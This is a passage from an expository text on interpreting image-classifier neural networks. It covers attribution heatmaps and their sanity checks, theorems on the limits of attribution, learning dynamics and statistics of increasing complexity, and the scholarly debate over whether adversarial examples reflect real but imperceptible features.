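where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out pixel i. The formula looks worse than it is. Start from the baseline image, restore the pixels one at a time in a random order, and note how much the score changes when pixel i comes back. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders. The values of all the pixels add up to the difference between the score of the image and the score of the baseline.

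Each pixel in an MNIST image has more than 10²³⁵ sets to go through, so programs estimate the average from a sample. SHAP, the best-known family of methods for doing this, often fills in the missing pixels from other images instead of making them white. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) used 7,300 sets when they applied SHAP to handwritten 0s.

### The same function, different heatmaps

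One example is the two-pixel function f = x₁x₂, evaluated at the point (1,1) with a baseline of zero. The gradient is x₂ for the first pixel and x₁ for the second, so both gradients are 1.

The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the pixels can be restored. Restoring the first pixel first changes the score by f(1,0) − f(0,0) = 0, and restoring it second changes the score by f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 1. The average is one half, and by symmetry the second pixel also gets one half. Integrated gradients, a popular method, gives one half each too. It averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the image and multiplies that average by the change in the pixel.

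Both answers are correct, because the methods measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of a small change. If we raise x₁ by 0.01, f goes up by 0.01. The Shapley value divides the score of 1 between two pixels that were both needed for it. The two gradients add up to 2, which is not a problem because rates of change, unlike shares, don't have to add up to the score. Neither method is designed to show what would happen if the first pixel turned white. For that, we have to calculate f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 1.

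At (1,0) the methods disagree more sharply. The second pixel has a gradient of 1, because ink there would raise the score. Its Shapley value is 0, because it already has its baseline value and restoring it changes nothing. Images of handwritten digits contain many such pixels, like the blank patches in the solver's explanation of a 2. With a white baseline, Shapley values, integrated gradients and the product of pixel value and gradient are all zero for every blank pixel, so their heatmaps cannot show that a digit depends on where there is no ink.

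Averaging can also hide a pixel that matters. For example, the XOR of two pixels is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. At (1,1), whichever pixel is restored first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other lowers it back to 0. Averaged over both orders, each pixel's effect is zero, although changing either one alone would change the answer.

Raskutti and colleagues make this point more generally by asking what zero importance means under each method. They compared five methods on ten MNIST 0s, the five a network was most confident about and the five it was least confident about. For the confident ones, the gradient heatmaps were nearly blank because the output had levelled off and small changes no longer affected it. Integrated gradients still produced a pattern, SHAP's was diffuse, and a variant of SHAP that takes the minimum contribution instead of the average gave a clearer outline of the digit. They conclude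 that such disagreements need not mean that one of the methods is wrong. A customer who wants to know why the machine misread a cheque would still have to know what the bank's heatmap measures.

### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo and colleagues ran the best-known tests of heatmaps. They reasoned that a heatmap that explains what a network learned should change if the network had learned something else. In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting nearest the output and working back towards the input, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. They tested networks for MNIST and for small pictures of clothes, as well as Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs.

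The plain gradient changed when the weights changed, as it should, and so did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced almost the same picture however the weights changed.

The results for integrated gradients and for gradient times pixel value were harder to interpret. When the signs were included, the similarity to the original heatmap dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. But people usually look at a heatmap for its shape, and the heatmap for a photograph of a bird still showed a recognisable bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised.

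For the second test they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that an image of a 3 might carry the label 8, and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of these labels. These networks do no better than chance on new images. Yet in the heatmap for a test image of a 0, Guided Backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of the digit. Integrated gradients and gradient times pixel value changed the sign of the relevance at many pixels but left the 0 plainly visible. An analyst could easily mistake one of these heatmaps for a sensible explanation of why the image is a 0, even though the network could not recognise a 0.

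MNIST makes this mistake especially easy. Its background pixels are 0, so multiplying them by any gradient, even a random one, gives 0. Only the ink can show up in the heatmap, which therefore has the shape of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an ordinary edge detector, which doesn't use a network, and its output looked strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps.

LRP has a similar weakness. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), which proposes a rival method, LRP heatmaps of a bird keep their structure after several blocks of the network's weights are randomised. Later results also suggest that a method can pass on one network and do badly on another. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, changed substantially in the 2018 label test. But on a crop-disease classifier in *FedXCrop* (2026), its heatmaps still had a correlation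 of 0.75 with the originals after the final classifying layer was randomised, and 0.81 after the next block was too. Grad-CAM's correlation was below 0.4 at both stages. That test used only 40 images. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) also mentions published criticism of randomising from the top down, though it still uses the test as one check among others. Even a heatmap that passes could be misleading, because passing shows only that it depends on the weights.

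### What a heatmap cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this can happen at any image for many popular methods. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the network's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, each pixel gets the value it would get from its own function alone. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties, which their supporters often present as advantages.

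One pixel is enough to see the difficulty. Compare the functions

f(x) = x  and  g(x) = 3x − 4x²

at x = 0.5, with a baseline of 0. Both are 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at x = 0.5. Completeness therefore forces any such method to give the pixel 0.5 in both cases. But f has a slope of 1 there and g has a slope of 3 − 8x = −1, so making the pixel darker raises one score and lowers the other. A positive value does not tell us which.

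The theorem applies to any class of networks rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions. For any behaviour near an image and any attribution value, some network in the class has both. Someone who has only the heatmap therefore cannot be sure of doing better than guessing whether increasing a pixel's value raises the score, or whether the pixel matters locally at all. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which can be used to answer both questions correctly, but only for sufficiently small changes.

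This result describes the worst case, which networks trained on digits might avoid. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks on MNIST, with an average accuracy of 99%. On 20 test images, they varied sampled pixels by up to a tenth of their range and compared the networks' behaviour with what the heatmaps suggested. All five methods they tried, including the gradient and SmoothGrad, were close to random guessing, and the results on two other image datasets were similar. On tables of data with a few columns, the simpler methods sometimes did much better. The image test is harsh because a single pixel rarely matters much and people read heatmaps by region. But the theorem extends to groups of pixels, so looking at regions does not avoid the problem in principle.

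*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) identifies a different limit. Its computer-checked proof shows that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally good models may rely on different features from a correlated group, so a ranking that fits one model can be wrong for another. The paper's case studies come from finance, but neighbouring pixels in handwriting are also correlated. The limit matters less to the view that explaining single decisions is enough, because an explanation of one network's answer does not have to fit any other network.

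Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the cruder approach of stating the question precisely and then running the network many times. Suppose we want to know whether the output moves by more than 1% when ten watermark pixels change by up to 5%. If the output cannot change faster than the input, roughly 20,000 runs will detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For the textbook's digit network, 20,000 runs take about 480 million multiplications, which a laptop can easily handle.

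### Newer evaluations on image classifiers

A common test of faithfulness deletes pixels in order, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and records how quickly the network's confidence in its answer falls. A second version inserts pixels into a blurred or blank image in the same order. The area under the curve of confidence against the number of pixels changed should be small for deletion and large for insertion, compared with a random order of pixels.

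Some heatmaps do well. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM beat a random order over 200 images of hands, scoring 0.081 against 0.211 on deletion, where lower is better, and 0.888 against 0.605 on insertion, where higher is better. On a plant-disease classifier in *AgroVisNet* (2026), two Grad-CAM methods beat the random order on insertion, with 0.932 and 0.925 against 0.902, but did worse on deletion, with 0.356 and 0.340 against 0.225. The paper attributes this to the leaf filling most of the picture and the evidence being spread all over it.

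*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports a negative result for heatmaps on detectors of AI-generated images, although it notes that several methods beat a random baseline on photographs of objects. It argues that a random order is too weak a baseline and that heatmaps should have to beat the best trivial order. On MNIST, an obvious candidate is to delete the darkest pixels first. This requires no knowledge of the network and would probably beat a random order easily, since most randomly selected pixels are blank background.

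Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested the use of heatmaps that their defenders mention most often. In 2019, Lapuschkin and others applied LRP to a network that recognised horses, and the heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common in one class, so it helped to predict the class. People have cited the case ever since as proof that heatmaps reveal what a network has learned.

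Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. Accuracy showed that the networks trained on the first version used the watermark. When shown one dog and one cat from pictures like their training data, they gave the dog the higher dog score 92% of the time, but only 79% of the time when the watermark was unrelated to the class. The networks trained on the second version scored about 89% on every version.

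The heatmaps barely reflected this difference. All five methods, including two forms of LRP, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in all three groups, even for networks trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained 2% or 3%.

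They then reversed the colour code, so that high pixel values stood for dark instead of bright. The pictures look the same to a person, and the networks performed about as well as before. But with Gradient SHAP and ε-LRP, the watermark now received less importance than the same area without it. These methods seem to respond largely to the size of the pixel values. The experiments used a single type of network and each method's default settings, and informative watermarks did receive slightly more importance than uninformative ones. Still, a heatmap that highlights a watermark is poor evidence that the network uses it.

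### Where the network looked and what it found there

Suppose all this were fixed, and a heatmap correctly marked the top bar of a 7 as the region that decided the answer. The heatmap would look much the same whether the answer depended on the bar's length, angle or darkness, or on the corner where it meets the downstroke. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) makes this objection to heatmaps in general, because they highlight where a model detects something without explaining what it detects there.

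Explanations of single decisions also do not combine into a criterion, because the next person's 7 will have its bar on different pixels. Heatmaps for all 10,000 test images would contain 7.84 million numbers, and somebody would still have to work out what the marked regions have in common. Exact explanations of single answers, such as sufficient reasons, have the same limitation.

Defenders can reply that they never promised a criterion, and that it is sometimes enough to know which part of an image mattered. In *Cluster Paths* (2025), heatmaps for a network that classifies photographs of faces mostly marked the hair when the network was right, and the eyes, nose and mouth when it was wrong. That comparison covered only four images, but it would give an engineer something to investigate. The watermark on the horse photographs is a better example. A heatmap drew attention to the photographer's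 mark, and nobody had to understand how the network recognised horses to see that the mark should not count.

This reply is sound if we treat the heatmap as a suggestion of what the network may have relied on. The watermark experiments show that such a suggestion needs a separate check, and that the check is simple. We can remove the mark, or add it to pictures of the other class, and see whether the answers change. For the cheque, the bank could erase or extend parts of the misread 7 and run the network again. That would explain the decision better than a heatmap does, without a theory of how the network reads digits.

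Heatmaps work well for watermarks because a watermark is a single familiar object, so anyone who knows which part of the image the network used can guess what it detected. This doesn't work for digits. A 3 is almost entirely one curved stroke on a blank background, and a heatmap that marks the stroke adds little to what we already assumed.

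## The view that the data and the training are the explanation

Heatmaps, solvers and circuit diagrams are all attempts to extract something readable from a trained network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suggest looking instead at how the network was made. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students understand those lines after a course on the subject. Yet Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels they grasp how the trained network works. They conclude that, at least for now, people can best understand a network through its architecture, objective and learning rule. For the textbook's digit network, these are respectively its two formulas, the cost C and gradient descent.

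### Why the recipe is shorter than the result

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that most trained networks can be compressed into a short description. A player who applies three rules in order of importance will never lose at tic-tac-toe, although 255,168 different games are possible. Nobody knows such a list for Go. Any short list would leave out much that still helps a player improve, which is why centuries of instructional books have largely failed to capture the game. Lillicrap and Kording expect the same of object recognition, because most of what a network needs to know for it comes from the world. They give the example of balloons, which are made of rubber or foil and often held by children or clowns, facts that nobody could derive from a principle. They say that even the "somewhat trivial" networks that classify MNIST digits do not readily compress into a form people can read.

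This argument is weaker for digits than for balloons, since a digit reader needs far fewer facts of that kind. The three rules for tic-tac-toe also describe good play, not any particular player. A network that never loses might still choose differently from the rules whenever two moves are equally good, so even when a task is very compressible, the network that performs it may not have a short description.

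Lillicrap and Kording also reject the comparison with a gas, Wolfram's example of a system that people can describe as a whole. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and have short memories, whereas the cells of a brain may each be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. A hidden unit is more like the cell, because its 784 weights are its own and depend on the whole course of training. But Lillicrap and Kording don't claim to have proved anything, and they accept that someone may eventually understand a trained network. They would count a description as understanding if it let people write a powerful network as high-level code, without training it. The researchers who wrote InceptionV1's curve detectors by hand have done this for one small part of a network.

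The recipe is short partly because it leaves out the data. The same 74 lines would train a network to read letters if given letters, or to follow a different rule if given other labels, so the code alone cannot explain anything about 3s. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge this by dividing a network's explanation into compact principles and data that nobody can compress. They say that a person who heard every image and label read aloud would not understand them as a whole. The textbook's 50,000 training images contain 39.2 million grey values, more than 1,600 times the number of parameters in the network. The data and the training can explain the network only if some short fact about the data determines what it learns.

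### The strongest patterns come first

This view is true of one simple kind of network. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies networks without σ, whose outputs are y = W₂W₁x. A single table of weights could compute the same outputs, but training two tables at once is more complicated because the effect of changing one depends on the other.

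They start with inputs that are uncorrelated and equally spread out. The only thing about the data that then affects training is a table Σ, which records how strongly each input goes with each desired output. Singular value decomposition splits any such table into a sum of simple parts called modes:

Σ = s₁p₁q₁ᵀ + s₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

Each mode links a pattern q in the inputs to a pattern p in the outputs, and the singular value s is the strength of the link. A digit classifier has ten outputs, so it has at most ten modes, each with a 28 × 28 picture as its input pattern.

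Take a network with two inputs and two outputs that has to learn

y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂

y₂ = x₁ + 2x₂

Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its first mode has strength 3 and raises both outputs equally when the sum of the inputs rises. The second mode has strength 1 and responds to the difference between the inputs, raising one output and lowering the other.

In the network, each mode has a weight a leading into the hidden layer and a weight b leading out of it, and its current strength is m = ab. Gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to b(s − ab), and b at a rate proportional to a(s − ab). If the two weights start out equal, then

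τ dm/dt = 2m(s − m)

where τ sets the time scale. While m is tiny, s − m is almost equal to s, so m grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ. A stronger mode therefore has a larger exponent. The growth slows down as m approaches s, and the full solution is

m(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/m₀)

If both modes start at m₀ = 0.001, training goes as follows:

| Time, in units of τ | Strength of first mode | Strength of second mode | What the network computes for y₁ |
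|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.18x₁ + 0.17x₂ |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 1.50x₁ + 1.45x₂ |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 1.64x₁ + 1.36x₂ |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 1.87x₁ + 1.13x₂ |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 1.98x₁ + 1.02x₂ |

At time 2 the network has almost finished learning that both inputs raise both outputs, but it has hardly begun to distinguish between the inputs. The first mode reaches half its final strength at 1.33τ and the second at 3.45τ. In general, the time needed to learn a mode is inversely proportional to its strength, apart from a slowly changing logarithmic factor.

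*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) later applied this result to a network that learns facts about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The distinction between animals and plants has a larger singular value than the finer ones, so the network learns it before it separates birds from fish or trees from flowers. Children also generally learn broad categories first. The order depends on having two layers of weights, because with a single layer and the same kind of inputs, every mode reaches half its strength at the same time, 0.69τ. The Simons Foundation's article on this research, *How Do Deep Networks of AI Learn?*, adds that the weakest modes are noise, which helps to explain why networks that train for too long start to fit accidents of their training images.

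The 2018 paper also shows why hidden units can look meaningless even when the network computes something orderly. If the initial weights are small, the data determine the hidden layer only up to an arbitrary rotation. Each unit's weights are then a mixture of the input patterns, and a different random start gives a different mixture. With enough hidden units, networks trained from different starts still learn the same function, which depends only on Σ. Printing the weights of single units, as Burrell did, would not reveal the patterns or show that the networks compute the same function.

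However, the textbook's network has σ, and pixels in handwriting are correlated. On an artificial task with 32 input patterns, Saxe and colleagues found in 2013 that a nonlinear network followed much the same curves, but they warned that this probably depends on the task. They also found that in MNIST, the input patterns that matter for the labels vary roughly independently of one another, as the theory requires for the modes to develop separately. Their training runs on MNIST used linear networks and measured how depth affects learning speed, so they did not test whether a digit network with σ learns the strongest patterns first.

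### Averages, correlations and finer structure

Researchers have tested a related prediction on ordinary networks. Suppose class A contains the two-pixel images (0,0) and (1,1), and class B contains (0,1) and (1,0). The average image is (½,½) for both, so averages cannot separate the classes. The covariance, which measures how two pixels vary together, can separate them because the pixels match in class A and differ in class B. With three pixels, we can put images with an even number of 1s in one class and those with an odd number in the other. Both classes then have the same averages and covariances, so only a statistic that involves all three pixels at once can tell them apart. The average is a first-order statistic, the covariance is second-order, and the three-pixel statistic is third-order.

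*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reported that networks begin by learning an essentially linear classifier, but left open why. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) studied which statistics of the data a network uses at each stage of training. They began with a single unit separating two classes of points. Its boundary was a straight line throughout, so the function never became more complex, but the direction of the line changed. At first the direction depended only on the difference between the class averages, then also on the covariances, and finally on higher-order statistics, which improved it further.

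For larger networks they used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. They made three imitations of the training set. The first contained random images that matched the average and covariance of each category but had no other structure. The second and third came from image generators and were increasingly realistic. They then trained copies of one network, with the same initial weights, on the real photographs and on each imitation, and tested every copy on real photographs.

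For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on the crudest imitation was as accurate as the one trained on real photographs. Networks trained on the second and third imitations matched it for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. In its first 50 steps, the network apparently learned nothing useful from real photographs beyond averages and covariances. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that two networks give the same answers, though, and Refinetti and colleagues call for more detailed comparisons. They also found that a small, fully connected network, like the textbook's, did better in the long run after training on the crudest imitation than on the second, which suggests that accurate averages and covariances mattered more to its performance than finer structure.

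Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design. They trained networks on real images and tested them on artificial ones as training progressed. They also offered a reason for the order. For an image with a single pixel x, whose average value is μ, the expected loss (the average cost per image) is

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + ½L″(μ)E[(x − μ)²] + ⅙L‴(μ)E[(x − μ)³] + …

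Each term is a statistic of the data multiplied by a derivative of the loss, then divided by a number that grows quickly from one term to the next. The later terms should therefore contribute little until training has adapted the network to them. Belrose and colleagues present this argument as motivation and do not claim it is a proof.

In one test, researchers edited photographs from one CIFAR-10 category to give them the averages and covariances of another. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned more than 40% of the edited images to the new category, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Later in training, the networks became less sensitive to such edits.

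Their other test used images that matched only the low-order statistics of a category. For CIFAR-10, these images look nothing like animals or vehicles to a person, and networks classified them well early in training but much worse later. For MNIST, images made from the averages and covariances alone are clearly recognisable as digits, and accuracy on them declined only a little. Belrose and colleagues think this is because these statistics are enough to produce realistic digits. The exception was photographs of house numbers, where no network ever did better than chance on images that matched only the first-order statistics. The researchers suspect that colours, fonts and backgrounds vary too much for averages to help.

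The MNIST result supports the view, since two kinds of statistic capture most of what makes these digits recognisable. It also makes the test less informative, because the artificial digits have strokes too, and a fully trained network that reads them may rely on either the strokes or the averages and covariances. Averages alone are not enough, as a template classifier gets only about four in five MNIST digits right. The phrase "averages and covariances" also stands for a great many numbers. Each digit has 784 averages, 784 variances and 306,936 covariances between pairs of pixels. For all ten digits, that is about 3.1 million numbers, 129 times the number of parameters in the network.

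### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, regard results like these as the beginnings of a science they call learning mechanics. They think the obstacle to such a theory is complexity, not secrecy. Their evidence that a theory is emerging includes solvable cases such as linear networks, the simpler behaviour of networks in the limit of infinite size, simple laws for measured quantities, progress in understanding settings such as the size of the training step, and regularities that recur across very different networks.

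Some of these laws describe the inside of a trained classifier. In neural collapse, the last hidden layer's values for images of the same class cluster tightly around their average, and the class averages end up equally far apart. Applied to digits, this would mean ten tight clusters, one of which contains the 3s. Another law, the neural feature ansatz, concerns the first layer of weights:

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ]

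The left side combines the weights of all the hidden units, and the right side averages how sensitive the outputs are to each pair of pixels. The law is inexact, but it often predicts the main patterns in the first layer accurately. It also avoids the problem with pictures of single units, because rotating the hidden layer leaves W₁ᵀW₁ unchanged. However, it depends on the sensitivity of the trained network, so it can't be used to predict those patterns before training.

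Simon and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in the theory. It has little influence on everyday practice, and people still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error. The solvable models that are nonlinear in both the data and the parameters each capture only part of what real networks do, and no framework unifies them. A network's error falls predictably as its size and training data grow, but nobody can reliably calculate in advance how fast. This view also needs a simple description of the data, which nobody has found.

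Simon and colleagues want a finished theory to predict coarse, average quantities, and say that it "should not aim to describe everything", because a theory that did would be as useless as a map at full scale. They also expect it to fail in many small or specially constructed cases, and a network with 30 hidden units may well be one of them.

Simon and colleagues leave the details to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology, while they compare learning mechanics to physics. Physics limits what biologists can find and explains some of it, but biologists don't derive the anatomy of a frog from physics. Simon and colleagues hope that a theory of training will likewise give interpretability researchers a firmer basis for deciding what to look for. On this account, data and training are only part of the explanation, and someone still has to examine the network.

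### Why this image is a 3

Suppose the textbook's network calls a badly written 5 a 3. The theory of modes and the experiments on statistics predict what networks tend to learn first, but this answer comes from a network that has finished training. The statistics of the training set are also the same for every network trained on it, so they cannot explain why two networks with different random starts disagree about an image. The complete recipe, including the random numbers, determines both answers, but to work out either one from it we would have to repeat the 150,000 training steps. If Wolfram is right about irreducibility, there may be no quicker way.

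In 2015, *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* asked what it would mean to understand artificial networks for which researchers already know every connection, the learning rule and the entire training history.

The best reply comes from networks that change very little during training. Each training step adds to the parameters some multiple of the gradients at the training images. If the output for any image changes in proportion to the parameters, then after training with a squared-error cost it is

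f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ)

where f₀ is the output before training, the xᵢ are the training images and the αᵢ are fixed numbers. K(x, xᵢ) is the dot product of the gradients at the two images, so it is large when a change in the parameters that raises the score for one also raises the score for the other. Simon and colleagues describe this as an exactly solvable case. It gives a real answer to the question about a single image: the network called it a 3 because, by the measure K, it resembled certain training images more than others. Someone could look up the training images that contributed most, and might find that one of them had the wrong label.

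This reply has two weaknesses. First, the formula holds for extremely wide networks whose hidden units hardly change from their random initial state, which Simon and colleagues consider unrealistic because ordinary networks learn new features. Second, the reply replaces the question of what makes an image a 3 with what makes two images similar. For a single layer of weights without σ, K is the overlap of the two images' ink, which anyone can understand. But for the digit network, K would compare 23,860 slopes for each score, and an explanation would add up as many as 50,000 such comparisons.

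Data are more useful for explaining a criterion that someone has already found. Pomerleau's steering network relied on grass because the roads it learned from had grass beside them. But those roads also had edges and surfaces, which presumably indicated where to steer just as well. The training images did not determine which of these cues the network would use.

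## Whether the network finds better patterns than people do

A digit network may depend on cues that no person reading digits would choose, much as Pomerleau's network steered by the grass. There are two possible explanations of why nobody can name these cues. One is that the network responds to real regularities in handwriting that people cannot perceive. The other is that it responds to ordinary properties of the ink, or to accidents of how the images were collected and processed, and people fail to name these cues only because they are spread over thousands of weights.

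People may have no words for the network's criteria if they cannot perceive the patterns it uses, as with Lipson's alien and its fourth primary colour. If the network relies on ordinary or accidental cues, the words probably exist and nobody has yet worked out which ones apply.

### The case for patterns that people cannot see

David Weinberger, who writes about technology and knowledge, made the boldest case that machines find better patterns than people do, in an April 2017 essay on machine knowledge that people will never understand. In *Alien knowledge* (2017), the blog post announcing the essay, he says that machine learning is more accurate than people in some situations and reaches its results in ways people cannot follow. People thought that knowledge meant finding a simple order in things, but Weinberger concludes that "knowing the world may require giving up on understanding it".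 Josh Clark's short note on the essay, *Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We'll Never Understand* (2017), quotes Weinberger's point that "alien" does not mean "wrong". He thinks the machines may be closer to the truth than people could ever be.

Robert Lucky, an engineer who had managed a neural network department in the 1980s, likewise wrote in IEEE Spectrum in January 2018 that people had taken second place in many instances. He listed handwriting among the problems where networks had made breakthroughs. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist interviewed for Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman* (2015), compares networks to bees. A bee looking at a flower sees a completely different pattern from the one people see, and neither pattern is an illusion.

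Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer experimental evidence for this position in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a network changes its answer. In one well-known case, small changes to the pixels made a network call a photograph of a dog an ostrich. Ilyas and colleagues argue that such mistakes often occur because the network relies on patterns that really do predict the answer, but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Many researchers had previously treated these mistakes as faults of the network.

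They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, written y = 1 and y = −1, the feature is useful if

E[y f(x)] > 0

which means that f tends to have the same sign as the class. It is robust if it stays useful when an adversary may add the worst possible change δ within a fixed limit:

E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0

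A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. As an artificial example, suppose each of 784 pixels varies independently and normally, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other. The sign of a single pixel gives the right class 54% of the time. The sign of the average of all the pixels does so 99.7% of the time, because averaging divides the standard deviation by √784 = 28. If someone then moves every pixel by 0.2 towards the other class, the sign of the average is right only 0.3% of the time. A person would hardly notice the change, because it is a fifth of each pixel's standard deviation.

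In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that many small changes to an image's pixels, each with the same sign as the weight it is multiplied by, can add up to a large change in a weighted sum. By changing every pixel's brightness by a quarter of the range from black to white, they made a simple classifier misread 99.9% of the MNIST test digits. People can see changes of that size but can still read the digits.

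### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the fragile patterns contain any information about real images. They used an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For each training photograph, they picked a target category, adjusted the pixels slightly until the network classified the photograph as that category, and changed its label to match. A photograph of a cat, for example, might still look like a cat but be labelled "deer". Nearly the whole training set then looked mislabelled to a person.

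They then trained a new network from scratch on these altered and relabelled photographs, and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. If the alterations had only exploited faults in the original network, the new one should have learned nothing about real deer. But when the new labels had been chosen at random, it classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly. Guessing would get 10%, and a network trained normally got 95.3%. On a set of larger photographs, the figures were 87.9% after relabelling and 96.6% after normal training.

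A stricter version used a fixed rule for the targets, so that, for example, every cat was given the target "deer" and every deer the target "dog". The visible content of the photographs was then misleading, because a network that learned to recognise cats by their shape would call real cats deer. The new network still classified 43.7% of the ordinary test photographs correctly, and 64.4% of the larger ones. It had learned to recognise deer from something in the altered cat pictures that people cannot see.

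This would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. If both networks learned the same fragile pattern from the data, reversing that pattern affects both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled photographs and found that the designs that learned most from them were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network.

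They also conclude that as long as a network depends on such patterns, nobody can expect an explanation that is both faithful to it and meaningful to people. An explanation in terms of ears and tails would leave out part of what the network uses. They suggest training the network to rely on patterns people recognise, but that would produce a different network without explaining the old one.

### What the critics found

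Distill, an online journal, published replies to this experiment in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested a mundane explanation of the result with random targets. Nudging a picture towards "deer" may add faint traces of visible deer features, and a new network could learn from those. Goh trained a simple linear classifier that could use only robust features. After training on the photographs with random targets, it classified 23.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly, so some visible information had leaked in. After training on the photographs with fixed targets, it got 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Leakage therefore does not explain the result of this stricter version of the experiment.

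*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that not every adversarial example works this way. The standard method adjusts an image's pixels step by step towards the target category. Nakkiran added a second aim, that ten other networks trained separately on the same photographs should still assign the image to its original category. The resulting images fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Images made by the standard method fooled a freshly trained network 52.1% of the time.

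He then repeated the relabelling experiment with both kinds of image. The table shows how often the new network gave an ordinary test photograph its true category, and how often it gave the category expected if it had learned from what the training pictures look like.

| Limit on the change | Images made by | True category | Category suggested by visible content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel | Standard method | 23.7% | 40.4% |
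| Each pixel | Nakkiran's method | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Whole image | Standard method | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Whole image | Nakkiran's method | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With Nakkiran's images, the new network learned almost nothing except the visible content. Even with standard images, the visible content had more influence than the hidden pattern when the limit applied to each pixel separately. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the researchers who ran the original experiment replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful patterns. They also thought Nakkiran's result supported their view, since the images that did not transfer to other networks also taught a new network nothing.

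Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns to find. The images are entirely black or entirely white, with slight noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. Black and white are 2 apart in pixel value, and a simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, gave a different answer for almost every test image after a change of 0.01. When training stopped after one pass, the network was robust. Fragility alone is therefore not evidence that a network has found something people missed.

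The definition of a non-robust feature has a related problem. If we take a robust feature of MNIST digits, such as the amount of ink in the middle, and add 1,000 times the value of a corner pixel, the new feature predicts the digit exactly as well as the old one, because the corner is white in every image. But a faint grey dot in the corner now changes the feature completely, so it is non-robust by the formula, although the corner contains no information about digits. Nakkiran considers the definition empty for this reason. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their formula allows such combinations, but say that their experiment excludes them, because altering only the useless part would not have taught a new network anything true.

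In another contribution to the discussion, Eric Wallace trained a network on pictures of clothes labelled with an MNIST network's answers, so a shoe might be labelled 2. The new network learned to read real digits to some extent without ever having seen one. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this is what they mean by learning features from labels, and that it works only if the original network's features are good. But the features the new network learned may have been ordinary ones, such as ink in certain places. So the fact that a network can learn from seemingly meaningless labels does not prove that people can't perceive the patterns it learns.

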